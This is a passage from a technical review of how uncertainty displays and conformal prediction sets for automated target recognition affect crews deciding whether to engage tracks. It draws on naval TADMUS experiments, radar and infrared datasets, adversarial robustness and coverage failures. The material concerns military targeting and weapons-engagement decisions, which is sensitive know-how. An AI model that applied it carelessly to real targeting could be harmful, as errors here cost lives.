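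The researchers take the lower ratings under pressure as support for the idea that time pressure may lead to over-reliance. This inference is weak because they report how often people attacked and how responsible they felt, but not how often they followed wrong recommendations. The only effect they report on the attack rate is from the type of scenario, so there is no sign that deadlines or advice changed what these soldiers did. With 36 people, the experiment could also have missed a moderate effect.

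Time pressure tends to increase reliance on advice that people see before they have formed a view. The evidence comes mostly from volunteers. Its effect on trained crews is much less certain, because the one experiment here with military participants didn't measure reliance.

### What a deadline might do to a list

The advice in these experiments was a single recommendation. No published experiment seems to have compared prediction sets or top-k lists under different response deadlines, although a thorough search might turn one up. In their test of passport staff, White and colleagues gave everyone the same time limit, so the results can't show what effect it had.

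Short sets probably don't slow a hurried person down much. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, they never made people reliably slower than top-3 lists did. With four types of aircraft, the longest set has four labels, which take two seconds to read at half a second each.

Zhang and colleagues' longest sets, with about 91 classes, would take about 45 seconds to read at half a second per label, compared with 5 seconds for a top-10 list. Long sets would also use up time on the tracks that most need a careful look.

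An operator in a hurry might well read only part of a list. Suppose a set lists eight vehicles from most to least likely, and such sets contain the true class on 95% of tracks. If the true class is among the first three labels on only 80% of tracks, an operator who reads three labels has effective coverage of 80%, because the conformal guarantee applies only to the whole set. This is a realistic concern, since the position effect among fingerprint examiners was strongest in quick comparisons. An operator who took only the first label would be using the set as a single label, though she could still see that the list was long.

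The length of the set might still be useful to her. Swaroop and colleagues suggest adapting the advice to the person and the difficulty of the case. People who copy advice too readily would see it immediately on easy cases but would have to give their own answer first on hard ones. A system could estimate difficulty from the size of the prediction set, showing a singleton at once and holding back a longer set until the operator had recorded her own view. But answering first took people in the timed puzzles 14 seconds longer on average, and a crew may not have that much time.

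### Broader labels instead of long lists

Another way to shorten a list is to replace several specific labels with one broader label, such as "lizard" for four species of lizard. *Hierarchical Conformal Classification* (den Hengst, Blin and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that does this while keeping the coverage guarantee. The designer supplies a hierarchy of classes, and the method looks for the set of labels $N$ with the lowest cost:

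$$\text{cost}(N) = (\text{labels in } N) + \beta \times (\text{specific classes that } N \text{ includes})$$

A small $\beta$ favours short lists with broad labels, and a large one favours specific labels.

Suppose the hierarchy for aircraft puts fighter and airliner under "jet", and all four types under "aircraft". A broad label's score is the sum of its classes' scores, so on the hard track "jet" gets 0.55 + 0.25, or 0.80. With the earlier cut-off of 0.15, the ordinary set is {fighter, airliner}. If $\beta$ is 0.25, that set has a penalty of 2 + 0.5, or 2.5. The penalty is 1.5 for {jet} and 2 for {aircraft}, so the crew would see "jet".

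Choosing the set with the lowest penalty from several candidates could break the coverage guarantee, because the choice might favour sets that omit the true class. To prevent this, the method sets one threshold high enough that all the candidate sets contain the true class simultaneously at the chosen rate. Adding scores can only increase a label's support, so the list of specific classes is always the strictest case. The threshold is therefore the same as in ordinary conformal prediction.

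Den Hengst and colleagues compared their sets with ordinary conformal sets on three collections.

| Collection | Labels shown, ordinary / hierarchical | Specific classes included, ordinary / hierarchical |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, 1,000 classes | 11.04 / 3.73 | 11.04 / 85.85 |
| Wikipedia abstracts, 14 classes | 2.67 / 1.23 | 2.67 / 4.12 |
| Music clips, 10 classes | 3.25 / 1.32 | 3.25 / 4.61 |

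At half a second per label, using broad labels would cut the time to read the average ImageNet list from 5.5 seconds to about 1.9, but the list would leave almost eight times as many possible classes. A person who needs the specific class would then have to choose again within the broad label.

Whether two short choices are faster than one long one depends on how people read the list. Liu and colleagues work through an example with 32 items in four named groups of eight. Under the Hick-Hyman law, grouping saves no time, because each of the two choices adds the fixed time $a$. If people read labels one at a time, they need to read at most 4 + 8 = 12 labels instead of 32. Reading one label at a time is the more realistic model for a list of vehicle names, so grouping probably saves time when the groups are familiar.

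The only evidence on whether people like hierarchical sets is a small test in which the researchers were the judges. They compared ordinary and hierarchical sets for 500 random examples and could tell them apart by length. Among votes that expressed a preference, 57% favoured the hierarchical set for Wikipedia abstracts and 71% for photographs. With "no preference" votes included, the shares were 52% and 58%. The test didn't measure accuracy or time.

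In individual examples, a broad label helped when it was a familiar word for a fairly narrow group, and replacing only two specific labels saved little. All the judges preferred "lizard" to a list of four lizards, but they also all preferred "ram, bighorn" to "bovid", the name of the family that includes cattle and sheep. For a tape player, the hierarchical set was just "whole", while the ordinary set listed dozens of objects from an ashcan to a wallet, and no judge preferred either set.

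For a crew, the choice of groups matters more than the length of the list. "Jet" is short and familiar, but it covers both fighters and airliners, which the crew most needs to tell apart. The method would choose it anyway, because its objective function counts labels and classes but leaves out the consequences of confusing one class with another. A designer could instead group three types of anti-ship missile under "missile" and keep "airliner" separate. A set with all four would then shrink to two labels, and the crew would still see that the track might be an airliner.

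## Simulated combat identification with alternatives or confidence shown

In the experiments on lists and sets, the evidence was usually a photograph, a text or a recording that didn't change while the person decided. A radar track changes as it approaches, and a crew has to follow others at the same time. Military researchers have simulated this kind of work for decades, but the most relevant experiments date from the 1990s and early 2000s, before current neural-network classifiers. They tested displays that listed the evidence for and against a threat or showed how uncertain a contact's identity was, but not prediction sets.

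### Describing the situation or recommending an action

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress*, by Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison, distinguishes status displays from command displays. A status display shows what is known about a situation, for example that a track is descending and hasn't answered a radio call. A command display tells the user what to do, such as "engage", without the reasons. A prediction set is a sparse status display because it names the possible types without the evidence for them.

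According to Hutchins and colleagues, research shows that people understand a system's state more accurately with status displays. They cite Andre and Wickens (1992), who explain that a person who receives a command has to work backwards from the action to the situation that would justify it. An officer told to engage a track would want to review the reasons before giving the order. Hutchins and colleagues also argue, citing Crocoll and Coury (1990), that users must be able to check a recommended action if a mistake would be severe.

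This helps explain why a crew might need to see a prediction set even after an algorithm such as risk-averse calibration has used it to compute an action. If the screen shows only "engage", an operator who has overheard an airline pilot on the radio can't tell which possibilities the algorithm considered. But understanding the situation better doesn't guarantee a better or faster decision. A crew with a status display still needs time to work out what to do.

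### Evidence for and against a threat

The US Navy set up the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS) programme after the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Its researchers built a prototype display for a ship's commanding officer and tactical action officer, who together decide how to respond to possible threats. *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* (Morrison, Kelly and colleagues, 1996) describes the prototype and a test of it with experienced naval teams.

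In earlier simulations, such teams made mistakes while using their existing equipment. Officers confused track 7003 with track 7033, or remembered a climbing aircraft as descending. Some kept their first assessment of a track throughout the scenario, regardless of new information. Hutchins and colleagues cite research showing that people tend to think of only a few explanations, based on early data, and find it hard to add others even when later data contradict the first ones.

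To counter this, the prototype included a panel called "basis for assessment". The system classified a track as a potential threat, a non-threat or unknown. The panel then listed the evidence for and against that assessment, and the assumptions an officer would have to make to accept it. The officer could also look at the rival assessments. For an invented track, the panel might show the following.

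| | Threat | Non-threat |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for | Descending; no transponder reply | Flying along a civil air route |
| Evidence against | Flying along a civil air route | Descending; no transponder reply |
| Assumptions | It is carrying a weapon | It is about to land; its transponder is faulty |

The crew can use the assumptions to decide what to check next. In an example from Morrison and colleagues, a track is a threat only if it is carrying a weapon, so the crew could send a friendly aircraft to look. The prediction set {missile, airliner} would also show the crew two possibilities, but the crew would have to work out for itself which evidence could distinguish them.

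A list of evidence can mislead if it doesn't show how strong each item is. Suppose three independent observations are each 1.5 times as likely from a threat as from a non-threat, and a fourth is ten times as likely from a non-threat. If the probability of a threat was 50% beforehand, the four observations reduce it to about 25%, even though the panel would show three items in favour of a threat and only one against.

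The prototype's "comparison to normal values" panel was closer to a list of candidates. It compared eight features of a track with preset ranges for threats and non-threats, and coloured squares showed whether each feature fit, did not fit or was unknown. Officers could point to a feature for details. In an example from Hutchins and colleagues, the track's radar signal comes from a Cyrano IV, a radar associated with the F-1 fighter, and the panel lists the threat as an Exocet anti-ship missile. The radar signal is evidence of the aircraft's type, but several countries flew the F-1, including France, so the signal alone could not show that the aircraft was hostile.

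Officers didn't like the panel or use it as its designers had intended, and the designers removed it from the next version. This is surprising because the panel supported the strategy officers used most, which was matching a situation's features to something familiar. An earlier analysis had found this strategy in 87% of the exchanges of information in which officers assessed a situation, while only 12% involved constructing an explanation. The result is weak evidence against candidate lists, since officers may have disliked the panel's format and not the comparison itself.

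### The test with eight naval teams

Eight teams took part in the TADMUS test. After training and two practice scenarios, each team worked through two simulated scenarios with its usual displays and two with the prototype added. The scenarios were peacekeeping missions in busy coastal waters, where teams faced many tracks in a short time, some of them highly ambiguous. The researchers varied the order of the scenarios and displays. Five specialists independently judged which tracks were most important.

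| Measure | Effect of adding the prototype |
|---|---|
| Important tracks that teams identified early or midway through a scenario | More (p below 0.05) |
| Important tracks that teams identified late in a scenario | No clear difference |
| Timely defensive actions against imminent threats | More (p below 0.05) |
| Warnings to tracks, or use of radar to illuminate them | No difference |
| Messages passing on sensor data | Fewer (p below 0.05) |
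| Share of messages about the important tracks | No significant difference |

Identifying an important track early helps because it leaves more time to query it, and querying was the best choice for most probabilities in the earlier missile and airliner example. The defensive actions also matter because crews had often forgotten such actions in earlier simulations.

These results are encouraging, but the statistical evidence is weaker than it looks. The test for messages about sensor data seems to have used 16 pairs of scenarios, two from each team. Pairs from the same team aren't independent, because some teams talk more than others or gain more from a new display. With eight independent pairs, the same test statistic would give a p-value of about 0.07.

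The test also can't show whether listing evidence against a threat helped, because the researchers didn't test the panels separately. Other parts of the prototype could easily explain the improvement. One panel plotted a track's altitude and range over time, so officers no longer had to remember whether it had been climbing or descending. Another showed when to take each planned action and which actions remained.

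Morrison and colleagues write that the "basis for assessment" panel makes mistaken attacks on friendly or neutral tracks less likely. Officers rated it highly for this purpose, but the reported results don't include how many friendly or neutral tracks the teams engaged. Taking defensive action sooner doesn't show that a crew identified tracks more accurately, because a crew that became quicker to treat every track as a threat could also have scored better on that measure.

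The researchers had expected better-informed teams to delay provocative actions, such as warning a track or illuminating it with radar. They found no difference in how many tracks teams warned or illuminated, and some of the specialists argued that these actions were not a good measure in such scenarios.

The prototype's data was also unusually clean because, as Hutchins and colleagues explain, it came directly from the program that generated the scenarios. At sea, the data would have come from the ship's sensors, which might lose a track or confuse two aircraft.

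#### Which panels officers used

Observers checked once a minute whether the two officers were attending to the prototype, and found that they were in 66% of the checks. The officers mostly used the upper half of the screen, which showed a track's current data, its history and the planned responses. The designers had grouped these panels for quick decisions about whether to shoot. The lists of evidence were in the lower half, with the more detailed information.

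Officers said the "basis for assessment" panel helped substantially when the evidence was ambiguous and they had time to use it. A crew with 20 seconds might never look at the panel, because reading several reasons for and against each possibility takes longer than reading two names in a prediction set.

Officers rated the prototype's usefulness at 5.97 out of 7 on average. They also asked for a way to override its threat assessments and track rankings. Morrison and colleagues suggest that officers reach an intermediate conclusion about a track and then use it to interpret further data. If so, an officer who can't correct a wrong label may have to work around it on every screen that uses it.

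### Probabilities beside the options

The TADMUS panels listed reasons without giving the probability that a track was a threat. In an experiment on driving and navigation decisions, Stephen Selcon tested the effect of showing a probability beside each option. People decided faster and felt more confident when the probabilities clearly favoured one option, and they remembered the details of the decision just as well. They took longer to decide when the probabilities were very close.

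If the same happened with aircraft types, scores would speed up decisions on the easy track and slow them down on the ambiguous one, where the top two scores are 0.30 and 0.27. The extra time could be worthwhile if the crew used it to gather evidence, but not if they only kept comparing the two scores.

Close probabilities also don't always mean a close decision. With the losses from the earlier example and no time to query, a missile probability of 0.51 gives an expected loss of 49 for engaging and 25.5 for holding, so the crew should clearly hold. At a probability of two thirds, missile is twice as likely as airliner, but the expected losses are equal. A crew that hurried whenever one type was clearly more likely could therefore hurry when it is hardest to choose between engaging and holding.

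A prediction set without scores avoids the distraction of small numerical differences. However, Selcon compared the same options with and without probabilities, so the results don't show whether people would decide faster from such a set.

### Symbols for an uncertain identity

Numbers that show uncertainty take up space on a crowded radar screen, and the operator has to read them one at a time. Finger and Bisantz (2002), in *Utilizing graphical formats to convey uncertainty in a decisionmaking task*, tested whether the symbol for a contact could show the uncertainty instead. They used degraded or blended symbols, which look less distinct as the contact's identity becomes less certain.

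Finger and Bisantz first tested five sets of symbols and found that people could sort the symbols and rank them by uncertainty. They then used three of the sets in a simulated radar task, in which people had to identify contacts as hostile or friendly. One display showed degraded symbols with numerical probabilities, another showed ordinary symbols with probabilities, and the third showed degraded symbols alone. People who saw degraded symbols alone did better than the others on some measures and equally well on the rest.

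So people didn't need exact probabilities to do this task well, and the numbers may even have hindered them. *Displaying uncertainty*, a later set of experiments, compared blurred and coloured icons, verbal phrases, numbers and combinations in a simulated share-buying task. The format made little difference, but people did better when the display divided the probabilities into finer steps. A display with only "certain" and "uncertain" symbols would therefore leave out useful information.

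Uncertainty was much easier to show in the radar task because there were only two possible identities. If the probability of "hostile" is 0.7, the probability of "friendly" must be 0.3, so one symbol can represent both. On the hard track, a faded fighter symbol would show that "fighter" is uncertain but not that the main alternative is an airliner. A scale from friendly to hostile also has no position for a neutral aircraft such as an airliner.

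A symbol halfway between hostile and friendly is also ambiguous because it could have two causes. One sensor might strongly indicate a hostile aircraft while another strongly indicates a friendly one, in which case the crew should check whether a sensor has failed or the system has combined two aircraft into one track. Or neither sensor might provide useful information, in which case the crew needs more data.

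*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) proposes an automated method meant to report uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to the user. A transferable belief model can assign weight to a group of identities without dividing it among the members. For example, one sensor reading might result in weights of 0.5 on {fighter} and 0.5 on {airliner}, while another results in a weight of 1 on {fighter, airliner}. Converting these to ordinary probabilities by dividing each group's weight equally would give 0.5 for each type in both cases. The original weights preserve the difference, but they lack the coverage guarantee of a conformal set. The method's usefulness to a crew would also depend on how quickly operators could understand the distinction, which would have to be tested with people.

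### Stating how reliable the advice is

A designer can also leave the recommendation unchanged and show how reliable it is. The meaning of the reliability figure depends on which output the operator sees. Suppose an interrogator on a soldier's rifle sends a signal, which transponders on friendly soldiers' helmets answer 80% of the time and enemies never answer. The system displays "friend" when it receives a reply and "unknown" when it doesn't.

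If the soldier encounters 50 friends and 50 enemies, the interrogator will give "unknown" for 10 friends and all 50 enemies, so one in six people with that label is a friend. If she encounters 90 friends and 10 enemies, it will give "unknown" for 18 friends and all 10 enemies, so nearly two thirds of them are friends. The device could accurately be described as "80% reliable" in both cases, but to know how likely she is to shoot a friend when it gives "unknown", she also needs to know how many of the people nearby are friends.

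Reliability can also vary from case to case, and a display can show the system's confidence each time. Tatasciore and colleagues (2024) tested this in an experiment where people could accept or reject a machine's advice. Showing the machine's confidence had no net effect on the measured outcomes. However, when confidence was low, people rejected more of the wrong advice than when it was high, but they also accepted less of the correct advice. They also decided more slowly and found the work more demanding.

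A general loss of trust in low-confidence advice could produce this pattern even if people were no better at telling which advice was wrong. Suppose the machine is right on 70 of 100 low-confidence tracks. Without a warning, a crew accepts 63 of the 70 correct recommendations and rejects 12 of the 30 wrong ones, so it responds correctly on 75 tracks. With a warning, it accepts 56 of the correct recommendations and rejects 19 of the wrong ones, so it still responds correctly on 75 tracks.

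The warning could still be worthwhile if some mistakes are much worse than others. In this example, it prevents seven cases of following wrong advice and causes seven cases of rejecting correct advice. If each mistake of the first kind meant firing on an airliner (a loss of 100) and each of the second kind meant querying a missile (a loss of 10), the warning would reduce the total loss by 630.

Tatasciore and colleagues found clearer benefits from transparency, which means showing people more of how the machine reached its advice. With greater transparency, people used the advice more accurately, made correct decisions faster, reported a lower workload and trusted the system more. This supports the idea behind the TADMUS panels that reasons can help people judge a recommendation. But greater transparency did not change how people responded to low confidence.

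### Target-recognition displays on current maps

No public experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have had military operators identify targets from a prediction set or a short list of candidates. The closest recent design work adds uncertainty to a single identity. *Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* describes two ways of doing this for targets that an automatic recognition system has placed on a shared tactical map. One prints the uncertainty in a label, and the other uses a dot that the user hovers over for details.

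The paper's main contribution is a repeatable way to test such designs. A military simulation program moves targets around the map, and the scenario pauses at decision points so that researchers can assess the user. The pauses make it easier to measure what the user understands, but they also remove time pressure when it matters most. A test of hurried decisions would have to keep the scenario running.

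A hurried operator would see a label immediately, but labels clutter the map when there are many targets. Showing the details on hover keeps the map clear, but she would see them only if she already suspected that something was wrong. If the alternative identity "airliner" appeared only when she hovered over a symbol for a fighter, she might never see it.

### Agreement with the online experiments

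Both the military results and the online trials show that people's opinions of a display are poor evidence of its benefits. The TADMUS officers rated the "basis for assessment" panel highly for preventing mistaken attacks, but nobody measured whether it prevented them. Babbar and colleagues' participants trusted prediction sets much more than single labels but were no more accurate with them.

Selcon's finding that clear probabilities sped up decisions fits Cresswell and colleagues' finding that sets helped most when they contained one class. Both suggest that people gain most when the machine's output points clearly to one answer. In Zhang and colleagues' study, however, sets helped most on certain photographs that were hard for the classifier. This is probably because participants had to find the right label among a thousand, so even a long set could include answers they wouldn't have thought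 of. Selcon's participants were choosing between options they had already been given.

Doctors diagnosed skin lesions much more accurately with a numerical score for each of seven diagnoses, which gave them information they otherwise lacked. Finger and Bisantz, by contrast, found no advantage in adding numbers to degraded symbols, but in their radar task the symbols already showed the uncertainty and there were only two identities to choose between.

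Experience seems to have mattered less in the TADMUS test than in the skin study. Expert dermatologists gained little from the classifier when they were already confident, but experienced naval officers did better on several measures with the prototype. Much of the prototype's help was with remembering tracks and planned actions, which experts may need as much as novices when many tracks arrive at once. A classifier's list of aircraft types would not provide that help, so a navy shouldn't expect the same improvements from adding prediction sets to a screen.

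The most serious problem in the online trials was that people followed sets that omitted the right answer. Naval officers might be more sceptical, especially if they can see the evidence against each possibility. But Morrison and colleagues don't report how their teams responded when the prototype's assessment was wrong, so we can't tell from the TADMUS results.

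## Tests of coverage on sensor data and unfamiliar targets

If a crew follows prediction sets even when they omit the right answer, its performance depends heavily on how often they omit it. The designer controls this rate only as long as new tracks resemble the calibration tracks. In target recognition they often won't, because the weather changes, the enemy adapts, and some objects belong to no class on the classifier's list.

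### Results on radar, aerial and infrared data

When the test data resemble the calibration data, conformal prediction has worked on sensor images much as the theory predicts. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) compared a single cut-off on softmax scores with two other ways of building sets, APS and RAPS. Median coverage reached the 80% and 90% targets with all three. The softmax cut-off gave the shortest sets. APS and RAPS exceeded the targets and gave longer sets, typically two or three labels with MobileNet, a small network.

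Hyperspectral cameras record many narrow bands of wavelength for each pixel, which helps distinguish materials. In *Spatial-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Hyperspectral Image Classification*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2024) built sets of possible ground-cover types for each pixel in three standard images. They report that the sets contained the true class at the chosen rate. The classifier examines a small patch around each pixel, and these patches overlap, so training uses some pixels from the calibration and test patches. The researchers prove that the coverage guarantee still holds if training treats calibration and test pixels alike. They also combined each pixel's nonconformity score with those of its neighbours, which made the sets smaller.

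However, the calibration and test pixels came from random places in the same image. A crew would have to calibrate on old images and classify new ones, perhaps from another season or sensor.

The classic collection for testing military target recognition is MSTAR, a set of synthetic aperture radar images from a US defence research programme. A computer assembles each image from echoes that a moving radar collects. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists ten vehicle types in the public release, including tanks, armoured personnel carriers, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers test on MSTAR under "standard operating conditions", where the test vehicles have the same serial numbers and configurations as the training vehicles, or under "extended operating conditions", where the test images differ greatly from the training images in the radar's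 downward angle, the version of the vehicle or the position of its movable parts.

In *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio (2024) built prediction sets for this kind of radar recognition with only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. The most direct test of the guarantee would be to calibrate under standard conditions and then measure coverage and set size under extended ones. No such results for MSTAR appear to be public.

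FAST-Vehicle, a newer collection of radar images of nine vehicle types from March and July 2022, would also suit such a test. *Bottom-Up Scattering Information Perception Network for SAR target recognition* (2025) trained a classifier on the July images and tested it on the March images. In another test, it trained the classifier on images taken at a downward angle of 26° and tested it at 31°, 37° and 45°. The paper studied single labels, but testing prediction sets on the same splits would show how far coverage falls between seasons or angles.

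Tests of prediction sets on sonar or infrared targets are also hard to find. Klein, Carr and Hampel-Arias (2022) used airborne infrared data with real targets, but studied other measures of uncertainty, such as those from groups of neural networks.

### New conditions and a new mix of targets

Blur reduced coverage well below its target in Zhang and colleagues' image-labelling trial. A crew would want the screen to show when this was happening, and longer prediction sets are the obvious candidate for a warning sign.

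In *Onboard Out-of-Calibration Detection of Deep Learning Models using Conformal Prediction*, Bhattacharjee and Jung (2024) tested whether sets do get longer when images are noisy. They used EuroSAT, which has 27,000 satellite images in ten classes of land use and land cover. They calibrated APS for four networks on clean images, then added the kinds of noise that camera electronics produce. The table gives the average set size for a coverage target of 90%.

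| Noise | ResNet50 | MobileNetV2 | InceptionV3 | DenseNet161 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Gaussian, lowest level | 3.22 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian, highest level | 6.39 | 1.74 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| Impulse, highest level | 6.93 | 1.25 | 0.91 | 0.93 |

ResNet50's confidence fell as the noise increased, so its sets grew to more than six of the ten classes. InceptionV3 and DenseNet161 were about as confident on noisy images as on clean ones, and their sets hardly changed. Temperature scaling barely changed how any of the networks responded.

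Bhattacharjee and Jung don't report coverage on the noisy images, but the set sizes limit how high it can be. An APS set with one class contains only the classifier's top label, so if no set has more than one class, coverage can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. If noise cut InceptionV3's accuracy to 60%, at most about 60% of its sets would be right, and they would look just like the earlier ones. Users can at least take ResNet50's long sets as a warning, but long sets don't guarantee coverage either, since six classes picked at random from ten would contain the true one only 60% of the time.

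Bhattacharjee and Jung suggest using the average set size as an alarm, and choosing a network whose uncertainty grows when conditions change. The alarm doesn't depend on knowing the true classes, which makes it attractive for military use. How well it would work with MobileNetV2 is unclear. At the 95% and 80% targets, the published average set sizes for MobileNetV2 are almost identical to InceptionV3's, to the third decimal place. That looks like a copying error, so only the 90% results are of much use for judging MobileNetV2.

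Coverage can also fall when each type of target looks the same as before but the mix changes. Suppose that sets contain the true class for 95% of airliners and 70% of fighters. If 80% of calibration tracks are airliners and the rest are fighters, marginal coverage is

$$0.8 \times 0.95 + 0.2 \times 0.70 = 0.90$$

In a war, the proportions might reverse. Coverage would then be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.70, or 75%, although nothing about the aircraft or the classifier has changed.

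Setting a separate threshold for each class maintains coverage when the proportions of the classes change. If airliners and fighters each have 90% coverage, any mixture of them does too, so the designer doesn't need to know the new proportions. But each class must still look the way it did during calibration, and each needs enough calibration cases of its own (at least 99 for a 99% target).

### Deliberate deception

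Unlike changes in the weather, an opponent's changes to how a target appears to a sensor can be chosen to cause classification errors. A calibration set of ordinary tracks gives no guarantee of coverage under such deliberate changes.

One defence is to include altered cases in calibration. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that coverage under attack rose or fell steadily with the strength of the alterations used in calibration. A suitable strength could keep coverage close to the target over a range of attacks.

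Another defence limits how much the classifier's scores can change when the input changes slightly. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) cites work on networks with such a limit. If no small alteration can lower the true class's score by more than 0.05, the designer can lower the cut-off from 0.15 to 0.10. Any true class that would have been in the set at 0.15 before the alteration will still be in the set at 0.10 afterwards. The lower cut-off also makes sets longer on ordinary tracks, and the hard track's set would again include the helicopter, which scores 0.12.

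Both defences depend on the designer's assumption about how large the alterations will be, and a full-sized decoy can exceed that size.

### Objects that are not on the list

If an object's class is not on the classifier's list, no prediction set can contain it. Suppose 10% of tracks are unlisted types and the sets have 95% coverage on the rest. Overall coverage is then 85.5%. Even if every set contained every listed class, coverage would be 90%.

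An empty prediction set can mean that the target is unfamiliar, but empty sets also have other causes, and many systems can't produce them. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), which uses conformal prediction to classify statements, takes the common view that an empty set is a sign that the input is too unusual for any of the classes.

With four classes whose scores sum to 1, the top class always scores at least 0.25, so a cut-off of 0.15 never gives an empty set, however unfamiliar the object. Some designers prevent empty sets on purpose. *Raman Spectrum Matching with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2022), which identifies substances from the light they scatter, always includes the top label in the set.

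Empty sets appear when a classifier is more accurate than its target coverage. If it is right on 97% of tracks and the target is 90%, calibration might give a cut-off of 0.90, and a track scoring 0.85 for fighter would get an empty set even though "fighter" is probably right. The randomised version of APS can also produce an empty set because the classifier is very confident. This happened in Bhattacharjee and Jung's tests, which is why some average set sizes in the table are below 1. The number of empty sets hardly changed with noise, so they decided not to use it as an alarm.

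Still, an empty set is always wrong, so with a 95% coverage target, listed objects under calibration conditions should produce empty sets at most 5% of the time. If 20 of the last 100 unrelated tracks had empty sets, something has very probably changed.

A single empty set is much weaker evidence. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 tracks are unlisted types and that 30% of them get empty sets, compared with 3% of the other 9,800. Unlisted types would then produce 60 empty sets and listed types 294, so only about one empty set in six would come from an unlisted type. The crew should treat a track with an empty set as unidentified, without concluding that it is an unlisted type.

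Some systems display a number that serves the same purpose. *Inductive Conformal Prediction Enhanced LSTM-SNN Network* (2024) describes a system that distinguishes drones from birds on airport radar and gives each identification a "confidence" and a "credibility". In conformal prediction, credibility usually means the highest p-value of any class, and confidence is 1 minus the second-highest. Low credibility means the object would be an unusual example of any class on the list. In the earlier example with 19 calibration tracks, the easy track has a credibility of 0.85 and a confidence of 0.95, and the hard track has a credibility of 0.30 and a confidence of 0.85.

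A very large set is also ambiguous, because it may come from an unlisted object or from a familiar one in fog. If the object is unlisted, an operator who treats the set as a shortlist will be choosing among answers that are all wrong.

But an unlisted object may also produce a short set that looks confident. One reason to expect this is Hein and colleagues' proof that a common type of network is overconfident far from its training data. *Uncertainty Quantification for Acoustic-Based Drone Detection and Localization under Adverse Noise Conditions* (Çayli, Xiao and Wang, 2026) gives another. Its conformal method for locating drones by sound reliably reached its coverage target, but the models tended to remain highly confident when the input contained only noise and no drone. An unlisted cruise missile might likewise get the set {fighter}, and its display would look exactly like the easy track's.

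### Coverage among the tracks a crew considers engaging

Coverage is an average over all tracks, so the prediction sets that omit the true class can be concentrated among the tracks a crew considers engaging. If a ship's system classifies 10,000 tracks with 95% coverage, about 500 sets omit the true class, and those could include the sets for all 100 tracks that the crew considers engaging.

| Tracks | Number | Sets without the true class | Coverage |
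|---|---|---|---|
| Considered for engagement | 100 | 40 | 60% |
| All others | 9,900 | 460 | 95.4% |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

This can happen because a crew chooses which tracks to consider partly from what the display shows. If an airliner gets the set {missile}, that error puts it among the 100 tracks, whereas a missile that gets the set {airliner} is left out. Errors that make harmless objects look dangerous are therefore concentrated in the 100 tracks.

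*Selecting informative conformal prediction sets with false coverage rate control* (2024) warns that coverage may be much lower among selected cases. One of its examples is a user who only wants to see sets that exclude a particular class. A display that hid every track with "airliner" in its set would select tracks this way. Any airliner still on the screen would have a wrong set, because its set would not include "airliner". If 30 of the 100 remaining tracks were airliners, coverage among those 100 could be no higher than 70%.

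A system can classify only the objects its detector has found. This limit matters in aerial and satellite surveillance, and Copley, Finlay and Hiett (2024) applied conformal prediction to object detectors for this use in *The Uncertain Object*. *Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Detection of Railway Signals* (2023) reports results for a similar system, which draws a box around each signal in a photograph. Only 10.6% of the original boxes contained the whole signal. Enlarging them by conformal prediction raised this to 92.1% with one method and 89.4% with another, against a target of 90%.

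Those percentages leave out signals that the detector missed. If a detector finds 70 of 100 vehicles and the prediction sets include the correct label for 90% of those it finds, the crew gets a correct set for only 63 of the 100. Raising the coverage target can't produce sets for the 30 vehicles the detector missed.

### Successive frames of one track

A radar or camera may classify the same object many times as it approaches. If each frame's set has 95% coverage and a track has 20 frames, the chance that all 20 sets contain the true class depends on how the errors are related. If they are independent, it is

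$$0.95^{20} \approx 0.36$$

With 20 frames per track and 95% coverage per frame, the share of tracks with correct sets throughout depends on how the errors are distributed. If each track's sets are either all correct or all wrong, that share is 95%. If every track has exactly one frame with a wrong set, no track has correct sets throughout.

The errors on real tracks are unlikely to be independent, since the aircraft, the weather and often the viewing angle stay much the same from one frame to the next. If errors were independent, 20 wrong sets in a row would be practically impossible, but if they affect whole tracks, such a run would occur on one track in 20. An operator who has seen {missile} 20 times in a row might therefore have little more evidence than the first set gave.

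Dependence also reduces the effective size of a calibration set. A set of 1,000 frames from ten tracks is closer to ten independent cases than to 1,000. *Physics-Informed Learning for Robust Acoustic Localization with Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), a paper on locating sound sources, treats each position, not each detection, as a calibration case because detections from one position share an acoustic signature. *EchoHawk* (2026), a study of drone detection by sound, warns against a related mistake, data leakage between recordings from one session. If frames from the same session appear in both training and test data, a classifier can do well by recognising the session instead of the drone.

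A designer can get a guarantee for whole tracks by giving each calibration track a single nonconformity score, taken from its worst frame. If the true class scores 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20 in three frames, the nonconformity scores are 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, and the track's score is 0.80. With a threshold set from these track scores, 95% of new tracks will have the true class in the prediction set in every frame. The sets will be longer than usual, and a 95% target requires at least 19 calibration tracks, however many frames each contains. New tracks must also be similar in length to the calibration tracks, because a longer track has more chances to include a bad frame.

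Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, used one case per flight for a different purpose, which was to warn a test pilot to abandon a manoeuvre before the aircraft exceeds a safety limit. They simulated 50 flights that became unsafe and took one observation from each, 0.25 seconds before the failure. The guarantee therefore limits the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning, which is what a pilot cares about. In tests on 500 simulated flights, that share stayed within the guaranteed limit. Collecting 50 real tracks that ended in a mistaken engagement would be much harder.

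Another option is to combine the frames first and then calibrate the combined result. In *Fast UAV Classification Based on Radar Trajectory Sequences*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) do the combining step for drones and birds, using a model that learns how quickly the influence of past frames should fade. A designer could then build one prediction set per track from the combined scores, again with one calibration score per track.

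### Ways to restore coverage

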